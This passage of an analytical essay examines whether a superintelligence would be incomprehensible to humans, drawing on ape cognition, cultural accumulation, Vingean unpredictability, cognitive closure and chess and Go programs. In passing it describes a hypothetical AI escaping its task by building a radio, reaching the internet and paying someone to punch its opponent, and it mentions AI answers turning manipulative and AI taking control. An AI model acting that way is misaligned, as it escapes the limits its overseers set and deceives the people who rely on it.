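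A species can make its first advance in an area only once. Before people developed physics, nobody could calculate where a planet would be next year. Astronomers can now do this very accurately, so a smarter being could only add accuracy. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, but they can't discover it a second time. Humans once used no energy except what they got from food, and now they use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A superintelligence could use more, but Vinding would count that as the kind of quantitative increase humanity already achieves every year.

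Neither ability is all-or-nothing. Cantlon and Piantadosi mention Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to understand sentences, although his own utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old's. Wild chimpanzees learn local traditions from one another and can use around 20 kinds of tool. But a small difference in how well a species passes on knowledge can have enormous effects. Suppose each generation forgets 10% of what the last one knew, adds discoveries equal to 5% of it, and works out another ten ideas from scratch. The species' knowledge will level off at 200 ideas, when each generation forgets 20 and gains 20. If each generation forgets only 4%, it will gain more than it loses no matter how much the species already knows, so the species' knowledge will never stop growing.

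In this example, forgetting drops from 10% to 4% without anyone acquiring a new ability, and a species whose knowledge stagnated becomes one whose knowledge keeps accumulating. So Vinding may be right about the size of the difference between us and chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees have a little culture. But the example also implies that an ordinary improvement can have very large effects if it crosses a threshold, and nobody has shown that humans have already crossed the last one.

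A larger problem with Vinding's argument is that even though evolution can be discovered only once, there may be other things left to discover or acquire. Vinding's own examples suggest that there are. People had language long before they had writing, which gave them a way to store knowledge outside their heads for the first time. Someone living 20,000 years ago could have argued that no step as great as speech could happen again.

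There may be some ability that all humans still lack entirely. We shouldn't expect to be able to name it, since no chimpanzee could have named physics as something it lacked. Our failure to think of such an ability is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and no evidence that one does. Vinding says only that the step to symbolic language cannot be repeated "in many respects". He has shown that repeating that step would not bring the same gain again, but whether there is a different step remains open.

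### Chimpanzees, leopards and cats

If more intelligence reliably brought dominance, the more intelligent species should dominate in other pairs too. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests looking at chimpanzees and leopards. Most people would guess that chimpanzees are more intelligent, but they haven't tamed leopards or driven them out of the forest. Leopards sometimes eat chimpanzees. Boesch (1991), in *The Effects of Leopard Predation on Grouping Patterns in Forest Chimpanzees*, studied this predation in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast.

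Neither chimpanzees nor big cats control the other. At Mahale in Tanzania, a group of chimpanzees once surrounded a leopard's den and killed a cub. Kyoto University's *Causes of mortality in M group chimpanzees during 19 years (1980-1999)* lists 207 deaths in one community there. Predators, probably lions, caused at least six, all in 1989, while attacks by other chimpanzees caused 18. The cause of 91 deaths is unknown, so predators may have killed more.

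One explanation, suggested by a commenter, is that intelligence may be of limited use against teeth and claws until an animal is smart enough to make better weapons than other animals are born with. Humans with bows and arrows have passed that point, but chimpanzees haven't. Another commenter adds that most conflicts in nature aren't fights to the finish, and that thinking ahead can be a disadvantage. For example, if two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, however clever they are.

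A leopard is a cat, so this comparison also bears on the step from cat to chimpanzee, the lowest in the gap argument. Chimpanzees can do things cats can't, such as fishing for termites with a stick, but they have no more power over house cats than over leopards. There are hundreds of millions of house cats and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, mainly because humans like to live with cats. The ratio of cortical neurons is far larger between chimpanzees and cats than between humans and chimpanzees, yet the step from chimpanzee to human brought by far the larger gain in power.

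If capability means power over other species and the environment, premise 3 is false as stated, because only one of the two steps from cat to human brought a large gain. A defender of the gap argument could say that the gains are accelerating, so a small gain followed by a huge one points to an even larger one next. A critic could say that humans crossed a threshold once and that the next step will be ordinary again. Both accounts fit the two steps. The one large gain shows that such gains are possible, but we can't tell from it how often they happen.

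### Why culture needed a different brain

Culture can't fully explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees have had just as long to develop it and haven't advanced beyond tools like sticks and stones. Something about human ancestors must have made culture accumulate, so the culture explanation may weaken the gap argument less than it has so far seemed to.

The explorers who starved had human brains but the wrong culture, and apes raised among people are the opposite case. These apes learn more than other apes, but Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that they never reach the level of a human child, even when they get more direct teaching than a child does. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that human infants understand other people's actions as rational ways of reaching a goal by nine months, while apes take two or three years to develop similar skills, whether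 or not humans raised them.

In Henrich and Muthukrishna's account, useful knowledge gave an advantage to individuals who could learn more of it. This favoured bigger brains, which could in turn hold more knowledge. Over about two million years the human line gained 56 billion neurons, which they think evolved mainly for learning from others rather than for solving problems alone. If so, humans probably needed both bigger brains and culture to become powerful.

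The change that set this off needn't have been an increase in raw brainpower. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a hypothesis that it was helplessness in infancy. On this account, a young chimpanzee can soon explore by itself, while a human baby can't and so spends its first year watching its caregivers, and the habit of learning from others lasts. Being social isn't sufficient, though, since dogs haven't built anything even though they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks, according to Herrmann and colleagues.

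A gap as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans may therefore depend less on how intelligent a mind is than on whether it can start accumulating knowledge. This gives the gap argument some support, because a machine could have advantages in accumulating knowledge that no animal has ever had.

### How a machine could gain a comparable step

The comments under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggest several advantages an AI could have over humans. It takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, whose expertise dies with them. An AI could copy itself in minutes, and the copy would know everything the original knew. Copies could share memories, so a lesson one of them learned would be available to all of them within a day. They could run faster than people. They could also change their own design, while people have few ways to improve their brains.

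These differences could be very large even if they are all differences of speed. One commenter objects that they are, since a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and humans already do. In the earlier example, a society forgets 4% of its knowledge each generation and discovers another 5%, so its knowledge grows by about 1% a generation once it is large. A society whose perfect copying eliminated forgetting would grow its knowledge by 5%. After a hundred generations, the first society would know nearly three times as much as when it started, and the second more than 130 times as much. A generation of software also needn't last 25 years. Another commenter imagines waking for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to feel completely overwhelmed after a few such days.

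Some of the machine's advantages are also zero-to-one differences in Vinding's sense. For example, it could copy an adult mind, which no human can do even badly. Such a difference doesn't guarantee a great increase in power, since lizards can regrow their tails and humans can't, yet lizards are not more powerful than humans. But copying a mind is a way of passing on knowledge, so it is much closer than regrowing a tail to what made humans powerful.

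Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a collective brain works best when its members are numerous, well connected and different from one another. Too much connection can slow it down, because everyone adopts the first decent solution and stops looking. For example, over a third of the cars Americans made in 1900 were electric, but Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, was cheaper and had a longer range, and it nearly ended the development of electric cars for a century. A million copies of one AI that shared every thought might have very little variety despite their number. Its developers could train the copies differently or keep some of them apart, but the copies would then share less.

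Editing its own design may be harder for an AI than it sounds. Today's systems are enormous tables of numbers produced by training, not programs written line by line, so even their makers find them hard to read. But an AI wouldn't have to understand every number. It could make many altered versions, test them and keep the best, much as evolution did, but faster.

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right about humans and the same holds for AI, adding capacity should sometimes produce abilities that a smaller system lacked completely, even when both learned from the same material. One system could then become far more capable than the rest. If culture matters most instead, a system's abilities should depend heavily on what it can learn from others, and progress should come from many machines, people and institutions building on each other's work. Vinding expects this second pattern and therefore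 thinks a single AI is unlikely to suddenly surpass the rest of the world.

Today's language models don't settle the question, because they have large networks and have also learned from an enormous written culture. One commenter doubts that such a model could have done very much if someone had been given the computers and code for it in 1950, with no internet to train it on. A better test would be to give a very capable system almost no human writing and see how much of our knowledge it could work out for itself.

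## What it means to understand a higher mind only in part

Premise 2 of the gap argument is that a mind at one level only partly understands minds at the next level. Whether that is true depends on what "understand" means. If you lock yourself out and call a locksmith, you can't predict which tool she will take out first, but you expect her to get the door open. If she had shown you the tool beforehand, you might not have guessed that it opens locks, but you understand once she explains that it lines up the pins inside the lock. Even without an explanation, you can see that the door is open.

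The example involves five abilities: predicting someone's exact choices, predicting that they will succeed, recognising their solution in advance, understanding it after an explanation, and checking that it works without understanding it. You can have some of these without the others. The table compares four cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

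| | Chimpanzee watching a human | Eleventh-century person with an air conditioner | Chess player facing Deep Blue | Person facing a perfect tic-tac-toe player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting exact choices | Simple ones, such as where someone will look for food | No | Some moves, but not a whole game | Yes, except between equally good moves |
| Predicting success | In familiar situations | Only by trusting the builder | Yes, against most opponents | Yes, it will never lose |
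| Recognising a solution in advance | Simple tools at most | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Understanding after an explanation | Only simple tasks, by demonstration | Yes, after some physics lessons | Single lines of play, but not the whole search | Yes |
| Checking that it works | Sometimes | Yes, the room gets cooler | Yes, the game ends in checkmate | Yes |

Only the person playing tic-tac-toe understands the other side in every way.

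### What chimpanzees understand about people

Chimpanzees understand more about people than is implied by the gap argument, which relies on their failure to understand us. Herrmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees sometimes look where a person is looking, though less often than two-year-olds do. Chimpanzees also take account of what a person can see. In an experiment that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006, chimpanzees competed for food with a person who pulled it out of reach after seeing them go for it. The chimpanzees tended to approach from behind a barrier that hid them.

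Two years earlier, Call and colleagues had tested whether chimpanzees understand goals. A person failed to give a chimpanzee food, sometimes to tease it and sometimes out of clumsiness. The chimpanzee got nothing in either case, but it lost patience sooner when the person was teasing. It may have recognised what the person was trying to do, although the person's movements also differed between the two cases.

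False beliefs are harder, because the animal has to keep track of something that isn't true. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes a film in which someone in an ape costume hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. After the man goes away, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then leaves the scene. When the man came back to search, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the figure.

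Perhaps the apes were following a simple rule, such as "people search where they last saw something". Kano and colleagues tested this in 2019 with two barriers that looked the same from a distance. Some apes had learned that they could see through the barrier, and others had learned that they couldn't. Both groups then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while an object disappeared. Only the apes with experience of the solid barrier tended to expect the person to search where the object had been. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what the person had seen. But apes had shown no grasp of false beliefs in several earlier experiments, where they had to choose a container instead of looking at a screen.

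All these experiments use situations that chimpanzees might meet in their own lives, such as competing for food or searching for a rival. A chimpanzee watching someone sign a mortgage might predict that the person will reach for the pen, but not that the person will move house. It can predict many actions a few seconds ahead, but it misses any plan that depends on contracts, money or written records.

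The computer scientist Hal Finney thought that even if we were like ants to future intelligences, we might predict some of their behaviour, just as ants predict some of ours. That seems right, but we might not be able to predict the behaviour that matters most to us. Ants can reliably find the crumbs we leave after a picnic, for example, without knowing that someone may call an exterminator.

### Predicting a better player

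If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. This is called Vingean unpredictability, after Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital (an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety), restricts the claim to activities too complicated for perfect play. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, can predict each other well enough.

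The argument rules out only perfect prediction. If you had a 95% chance of guessing each of Deep Blue's moves, you would have about a 13% chance of guessing every move in a 40-move game. You would know a great deal about how Deep Blue plays, but you could still lose by playing the moves you guessed, because one bad move can lose a game.

You can also be sure of the result without being sure of the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's options. If you think Deep Blue has a 5% chance of playing a move, RandomBlue plays it with a 5% chance too. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you would have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

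You would also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have reason to worry, because it has probably found a better move than the ones you expected, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you can relax, because it is probably a blunder. Your list of probabilities doesn't include your knowledge that Deep Blue selects moves for their chance of winning. Arbital therefore rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

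To predict success, though, you need to know what the agent is trying to do and whether it is possible. If Deep Blue had only its king left, any competent opponent with a king and queen would beat it, no matter how intelligent it was.

An agent can also be unpredictable without being intelligent. A beginner's chess moves, for example, are hard to predict. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* considers an AI that searches among options people find hard to think about. Such an AI could regularly surprise people while being less competent than they are overall.

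### Recognising a solution in advance

Under Vingean unpredictability, you can't predict a smarter agent's exact moves, but you can often recognise a good one when someone shows it to you. Many brilliant chess moves, for example, are hard to find but easy to appreciate. Arbital uses the term strong uncontainability for the harder case, in which an agent uses facts you don't know to find solutions you wouldn't recognise as solutions even if you saw them in advance.

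Its example is cooling a house in the eleventh century. People at the time could have understood a plan to run cold river water over surfaces in the house, but they wouldn't have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool anything. The machine lets a liquid evaporate in pipes indoors, which takes heat out of the room. It then compresses the vapour, making it hotter than the air outside. The vapour gives up its heat there and turns back into liquid. Without knowing how pressure affects temperature, people would have seen only a metal box full of pipes. Even someone who happened to think of the exact design would have had no reason to build it.

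Two considerations suggest that a superintelligence would often find solutions like this. First, some subjects are complicated and poorly understood, such as human psychology, where people keep discovering unexpected ways to influence one another. Second, people in the eleventh century had no idea how much physics they were missing, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

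On the other hand, we know some subjects very well. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but leave the nuclei alone, and the nucleus is what makes an atom lead or gold. So we can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. The apparent absence of aliens is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because if such travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody seems to have reached us. This evidence depends on there being aliens who could have come.

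These considerations are about different subjects, so they can all be right. An agent might be strongly uncontainable in psychology and not in chemistry. But an agent may not stay within the subject we understand. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that can do no better than draw at tic-tac-toe, until it turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

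The air conditioner is a strange example for the gap argument, because it involves no gap in intelligence. As far as anyone knows, people in the eleventh century had brains as good as ours. A baby from that time, raised today, could become a refrigeration engineer. So one group can be strongly uncontainable to another just by knowing more. A superintelligence that learned new physics would very probably surprise us in this way, whether or not it had a different kind of mind.

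The failure is also temporary, because an eleventh-century adult could understand the drawing after some lessons on pressure, evaporation and electric motors. No lessons could teach a chimpanzee to understand it. The air conditioner example therefore supports premise 2 if "understand" means recognising a solution in advance, but not if it means following an explanation.

### Checking without understanding

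Even without lessons, an eleventh-century family could switch on an air conditioner and feel the room getting cooler. People can likewise check many solutions they could not have found themselves. It may take a powerful computer to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number, but anyone can multiply them by hand to check the answer. Mathematicians can now confirm some proofs found by AI with a program that checks every step.

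People can check only for the problems they think of. Several early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and leaks killed people. The chlorofluorocarbons that replaced them seemed safe in a kitchen, but they damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone knew. A family that judged an air conditioner by the temperature of the room would not have noticed the damage.

The danger is greater if whoever supplies the solution wants to mislead you. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* warns that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanations could not tell if the answers became wrong or manipulative. This claim is too strong for products of primes, where a wrong answer is easy to spot. It is more plausible for advice on running an economy, because the results take years to appear and have many causes.

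### Whether some truths are closed to humans for good

Urban thinks no explanation would help us understand a superintelligence, though one would have helped the eleventh-century family. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, describes this kind of permanent limit, calling a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp it. He thinks some things closed to a rat's mind may be open to a monkey's, and that some things closed to the monkey, such as the property of being an electron, are open to us.

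A property doesn't become less real because some creature can't grasp it. Ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it, and electrons exist even though monkeys can't conceive of them. McGinn sees no reason why everything real should be understandable through human concepts. Evolution produced our minds as it did our bodies, and we would be surprised to find a body that could do everything.

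McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It might notice that water freezes and wonder why, but it could never understand the ordinary answer because it could not form the idea of an atom. He argues that we are in this position about consciousness. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and examining the brain with our senses shows us tissue but not the experiences. He concludes that some natural property of the brain connects the two and that our minds can't form a concept of it.

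McGinn's own account gives a reason to be cautious about such claims. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke believed that our senses would always keep us from the true science of matter. McGinn acknowledges that Locke now looks wrong. People learned about atoms they couldn't perceive by inventing instruments and mathematics. McGinn compares us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds come to understand it as adults.

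Thomas Nagel had made a more general case for closure in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He considers people whose mental age stays at nine for life and who can never grasp some truths that other people know. If everyone were like this, one of them might still guess that some truths were beyond everyone's reach, and the guess would be correct, though nobody could confirm it. Nagel asks why we should be any different. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books makes the same point with a dog, which can't understand calculus, and suggests that we may likewise be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics.

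The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel objected that animals are a poor guide to what humans can understand. They argued that a monkey can't understand even a question about electrons, let alone the answer, whereas humans can understand questions about consciousness or free will and so should be able to understand the answers. Dennett added that among all possible books there must be one that gives the best solution to the problem of free will in under 500 pages of short English sentences. He asked why we couldn't understand that book if we can understand every sentence in it.

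The answer to Dennett is that the best book of a given length may not be good enough to teach its subject. One ten-word explanation of quantum mechanics must be the best, but nobody could learn quantum mechanics from it. A reader can also understand every sentence of an argument without understanding the argument. For example, someone can agree with every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true.

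Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, gives another reply to the objection. If animals lacked some concepts only because they lacked the language to ask questions, our having language might protect us from a similar limit. But animals can also be unable to grasp something for reasons unrelated to questions. Many philosophers think we can never know what it is like to be a bat finding its way by echoes, although we understand the question. If they are right, understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we can grasp the answer.

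Demircioglu claims only that human closure is plausible. He compares the argument from animals to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they have a sun and moons. That comparison seems about right, since the resemblance was a good reason to take the possibility seriously but not to believe that there were animals on Mars.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes a theory that humans can't represent at all from one that they can represent but find impossible to take in. It argues that McGinn's reasons support at most a limit of the second kind. Quantum mechanics gives an idea of what such a limit would be like. Physicists can write down its equations, teach them to students and use them to design lasers, but many admit they have no satisfying picture of what the equations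 describe. A superintelligence's physics might leave us in the same position, which would be very different from a chimpanzee's position with respect to our physics.

### Carrying out a computation and understanding it

Some people think closure is impossible for creatures like us. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Similarly, a pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of sum, but a computer that is general enough can run any program, and a better computer can only run the same programs faster or with more memory. If human understanding has crossed a similar threshold and chimpanzees' understanding has not, then a superintelligence could think far faster than we do, but we could eventually learn any idea it had.

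The part of this argument about computation is sound. Alan Turing modeled his 1936 abstract computing machine on a human clerk following rules with pencil and paper. Given unlimited paper and time, a person who makes no mistakes can carry out any computation a computer can. A reader commenting on Arbital's page applies this to Vingean unpredictability. The commenter points out that we could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program by hand, and wonders whether Deep Blue is better than us at chess or only faster.

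Carrying out a computation doesn't require understanding it. A ten-year-old who had never heard of chess could follow Deep Blue's program step by step and write down a winning move without knowing that it belonged to a game. In the same sense, we could follow a superintelligence by working through its program by hand. We would learn what it would do next, but we might understand why no better than the ten-year-old understands the chess move.

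The person also couldn't finish the computation. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second, or more than 18 billion in three minutes. Someone who took only a minute for each would need about 34,000 years of nonstop work for a single move. Being able to carry out any computation in principle therefore doesn't show that people could understand everything a superintelligence did or predict it in time to matter.

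Deutsch needs the stronger claim that humans can learn any concept. An ant's nervous system, with enough outside storage, may also be able in principle to carry out any computation, but nobody can teach an ant to do it. Humans can learn how, and they invented the idea. That is a very important difference, but it doesn't show that there is nothing further to learn. Someone with a notation for whole numbers of any size might think they could write every number, but they couldn't write one half.

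The threshold is also hard to locate. If universality is all or nothing, people must acquire it at some point in childhood, and some adults may never have done so. If it comes in degrees, there may be degrees above ours. Deutsch can reply that people differ in speed, interest and education, and that anyone could learn anything with enough of all three. We can't tell whether this is true, because we can't test what a slow learner could understand given much longer than a human lifetime.

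*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, uses the theory of computation to argue the other way, comparing people to a lower class of abstract machine and superintelligent systems to a higher one. But these classes differ in the memory their machines can use, and only machines with no fixed memory limit rise above the lowest class. A brain has limited memory, and so does any computer we could build, so strictly speaking both are in the lowest class. If we give both unlimited paper or disk space, both are in the highest class, so the theory doesn't put the computer above the person in either case.

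The remaining difference is one of quantity, which could still be very important. Yampolskiy's paper contrasts the seven or so items that people can hold in short-term memory with a machine that could hold a trillion. People can write things down, but they can recall only a few at a time. If an explanation depended on how a thousand facts fit together all at once, we might be able to check every pair without ever understanding the whole explanation.

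Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that approves or rejects loans by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. If it reports all hundred with their weights, nobody learns much from the list. If it reports only the two most important, the explanation is understandable but omits 98 facts that also counted. He concludes that an explanation of a complex decision can't be both completely accurate and understandable.

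Counting only a complete explanation as understanding is a very strict standard. By that standard we don't understand thunderstorms, since nobody can track every molecule of air. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher knows something true and useful, even if she doesn't know how much weight the bank gave her postcode. The paper makes a good case that some of a superintelligence's decisions would have no explanation that was both short and complete, but it doesn't show that they would have no good partial explanations.

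People can also combine their partial explanations. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in mathematics, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. Few people, if any, have understood all of it, but together, mathematicians have understood every part. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), written to an email list, the economist Robin Hanson admitted that humans are slow and have unreliable memories, but thought that "given enough of us and enough time" we can understand nearly anything important.

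Hanson's main argument, in a passage that Vinding quotes, is that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't understand anything abstractly. Humans can, and have whole sciences about how minds work. So a mind may be far above ours without being as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Vinding also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who considers a computer so large that it surrounds a star. Although no chimpanzee can work out anything comparable about us, we can already work out limits on how much such a computer could compute, and we know that messages between two of them would take years because nothing travels faster than light.

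Naam is right that we could know such things, but they are very general. Someone who knows how fast a signal travels along a telephone line knows nothing about the conversation. Chimpanzees understand some of our actions but none of the principles behind them. We might be in the opposite position with a superintelligence, able to state the principles it must obey but with little idea what it was doing.

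Vinge replied to Hanson in comments on a 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against the view that any mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way. He still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he had come to find Hanson's view more and more plausible. He described a superhuman mind whose conscious part might be little deeper than a person's but would have extraordinarily good intuition, because a vast amount of unconscious work lay behind it. We might understand what such a creature said, but it might not be able to tell us where its ideas came from, just as people can't explain how they recognise a face.

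### Minds that don't fully understand themselves

If "only in part" means "less than completely", premise 2 is true but nearly trivial. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, asks whether humans could ever fully comprehend what human thinking does. He uses a test from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that you don't really understand something until you can teach it to a computer. By that test, fully understanding human thought would mean writing, and understanding, a program that gives the same responses as a person in every situation.

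Charlesworth starts from a conjecture by the logician Kurt Gödel that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or the human mind can't correctly master some true statement of arithmetic, or both. In the second case, the statement concerns a property of the simulating program, so people would miss something about that program. Gödel assumed in his argument that human reasoners never make mistakes and reason only by formal rules. Experiments show that the first assumption is false and make the second doubtful. Charlesworth presents a theorem with a similar result that requires neither assumption.

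The limit applies to any person, group of people, or other real thing that thinks, so a superintelligence would also have a blind spot about itself. The limit is on how completely a mind can understand its own workings, so it gives no reason to think that understanding gets worse as the gap between two minds grows. The blind spot may be quite small, since the theorem requires only one statement of arithmetic that the mind can't master.

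Premise 2 supports the incomprehension conclusion only if it means that a lower mind misses something important about a higher one, and misses more as the gap widens.

### A chain of translators

Even if a superintelligence were too far above us to explain its ideas directly, intermediate minds might be able to relay them. Suppose we could understand a machine slightly more intelligent than we are, which could understand another slightly more intelligent than itself, and so on up to the superintelligence. Each machine could explain the ideas of the one above it to the one below, though some content might be lost each time. If each explanation preserved 90% of the content, about 35% would be left after ten steps and 12% after twenty.

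In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) doubted that a chain of this kind between languages could lead to a way of thinking completely foreign to ours, even with many links. Suppose that English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. Davidson argued that any evidence that we couldn't interpret some activity in our own language would also be evidence that it wasn't speech.

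If he is right, a mind too far up the chain would stop counting as a mind for us. Vinge suggested something similar in his 1998 comments, where he said that we might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence at all and might take it for another force of nature.

But we can have evidence that someone thinks without being able to translate their words. We could ask the Saturnian for a Plutonian forecast of the next ten comets. If all ten came on time, and the Saturnians couldn't have worked out the dates themselves, we would have good reason to think that somebody on Pluto understood comets. Arbital describes a huge alien machine whose purpose we can't guess. If it had superconducting cables that carried power efficiently to where the machine used it, we could infer that an intelligent being had designed it. Nagel's people with a mental age of nine could likewise see that physicists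 were talking to one another and that their rockets flew.

These replies work because we can recognise an accurate forecast or an efficient cable as a success. Davidson's doubt has more force for a mind whose successes we couldn't recognise, since neither its words nor its works would then give us evidence. But it would be strange for proponents of the gap argument to worry about such a mind, because people fear that a superintelligence might take control of things they care about, and they would notice that.

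### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is true if it is about predicting exact choices, because we couldn't predict everything a machine would do in any activity where it is better than us and perfect play is out of reach. It is probably also true if it is about recognising solutions in advance, at least in subjects that we understand as poorly as people in the eleventh century understood heat. Neither point requires a mind of a different kind, since the locksmith's customer and the eleventh-century family have the same trouble with other humans.

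Premise 2 is much weaker as a claim about explanations. Chimpanzees can't follow our explanations because, unlike us, they have no language that could express them. There may still be truths that no human could grasp, but the argument from animals makes this only a serious possibility, and Locke's mistake about matter is a reason not to be too sure of any particular example. A likelier obstacle is that some explanations would be too long for anyone to finish, or would require keeping too many facts in mind at once. We might then get a simplified version, and we would need another way to decide whether to trust it.

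The gap argument concludes from our partial understanding of a superintelligence that we could not identify any limit on what it could do. This doesn't follow, even if we could neither predict the machine nor understand its explanations. Someone who couldn't predict any of Deep Blue's moves would still know that it would never move a bishop sideways. We know the laws of nature less completely than the rules of chess, so we should be less confident about the limits they set, but we do know some of those limits.

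## How far people have followed machines that outperform them

Machines already beat the best people at chess and Go, and in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. We can therefore check how much people later understood of what the machines did. The incomprehension conclusion is about minds far above ours, so these cases can't refute it outright. But if being outperformed by a machine were enough to make its methods incomprehensible, experts would have learned almost nothing from any of these systems.

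### Lessons from chess and Go programs

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights for these numbers, so that the weighted total shows how strongly a position involves the concept. They used a computer to find weights that gave higher totals to lines of play AlphaZero chose than to lines it had examined and rejected. A concept found this way has no name, so people can see what it is about only by looking at positions where the total is high.

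The researchers kept a concept only if it was new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players, and as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in other positions of the same kind after training on examples of the concept.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried a new set based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain is roughly one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary positions.

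This experiment tested one of the five senses of understanding, whether people understand after an explanation, although the explanation consisted only of examples, without words. The grandmasters apparently did understand, at least in part. The result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many, because the grandmasters never saw the ones that were too hard for the weaker version of AlphaZero.

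*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined how far a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, relies on ideas that people already have. The researchers tried to identify familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, from the network's internal numbers. Their accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers, which process the position first, but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. So the network seems to move away from textbook ideas as it approaches a decision. Grandmasters might still be able to learn its unfamiliar ideas, as they learned some of AlphaZero's.

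Go players have had longer to learn from machines. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that some commentators, who were strong players themselves, first took for a mistake but came to admire as the game went on. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Professionals have since adopted several ways of playing that Go programs use. They now often invade a corner very early, which teachers used to discourage because it lets the opponent become strong in the surrounding area.

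In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much worse each of 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021 was than the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had hardly changed for more than sixty years, but it rose after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more moves that departed from all earlier games, and these new moves were better than those of the past.

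A player can improve by memorising a program's openings without understanding the game any better. Even a move that no human had played before may be one the player copied from a program. A better test of understanding would use positions from late in a game, which are too varied for anyone to have memorised.

### Guessing where a photograph was taken

In April 2025 Alexander thought he might have seen a machine do something as far beyond people as a helicopter is beyond a chimpanzee. The journalist Kelsey Piper had given a photograph of a beach to OpenAI's model o3, which correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The task resembles GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level photograph was taken.

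For *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Alexander chose five pictures that he expected to be nearly impossible to locate. The first came from Google Street View, and the others were his own unpublished photographs. He removed the hidden data that can record a photograph's location and flipped the pictures so that o3 could not easily match them to images online. He later added a sixth picture, which shows the whole house whose lawn appears in the fourth.

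| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, empty plain | Near the border of Texas and New Mexico | The right region, but about 110 miles off when he asked for an exact spot |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | A trail near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, to within 8 km |
| A student's room, about 2005 | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered only as an example, but the right period (2000–2007) |
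| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin |
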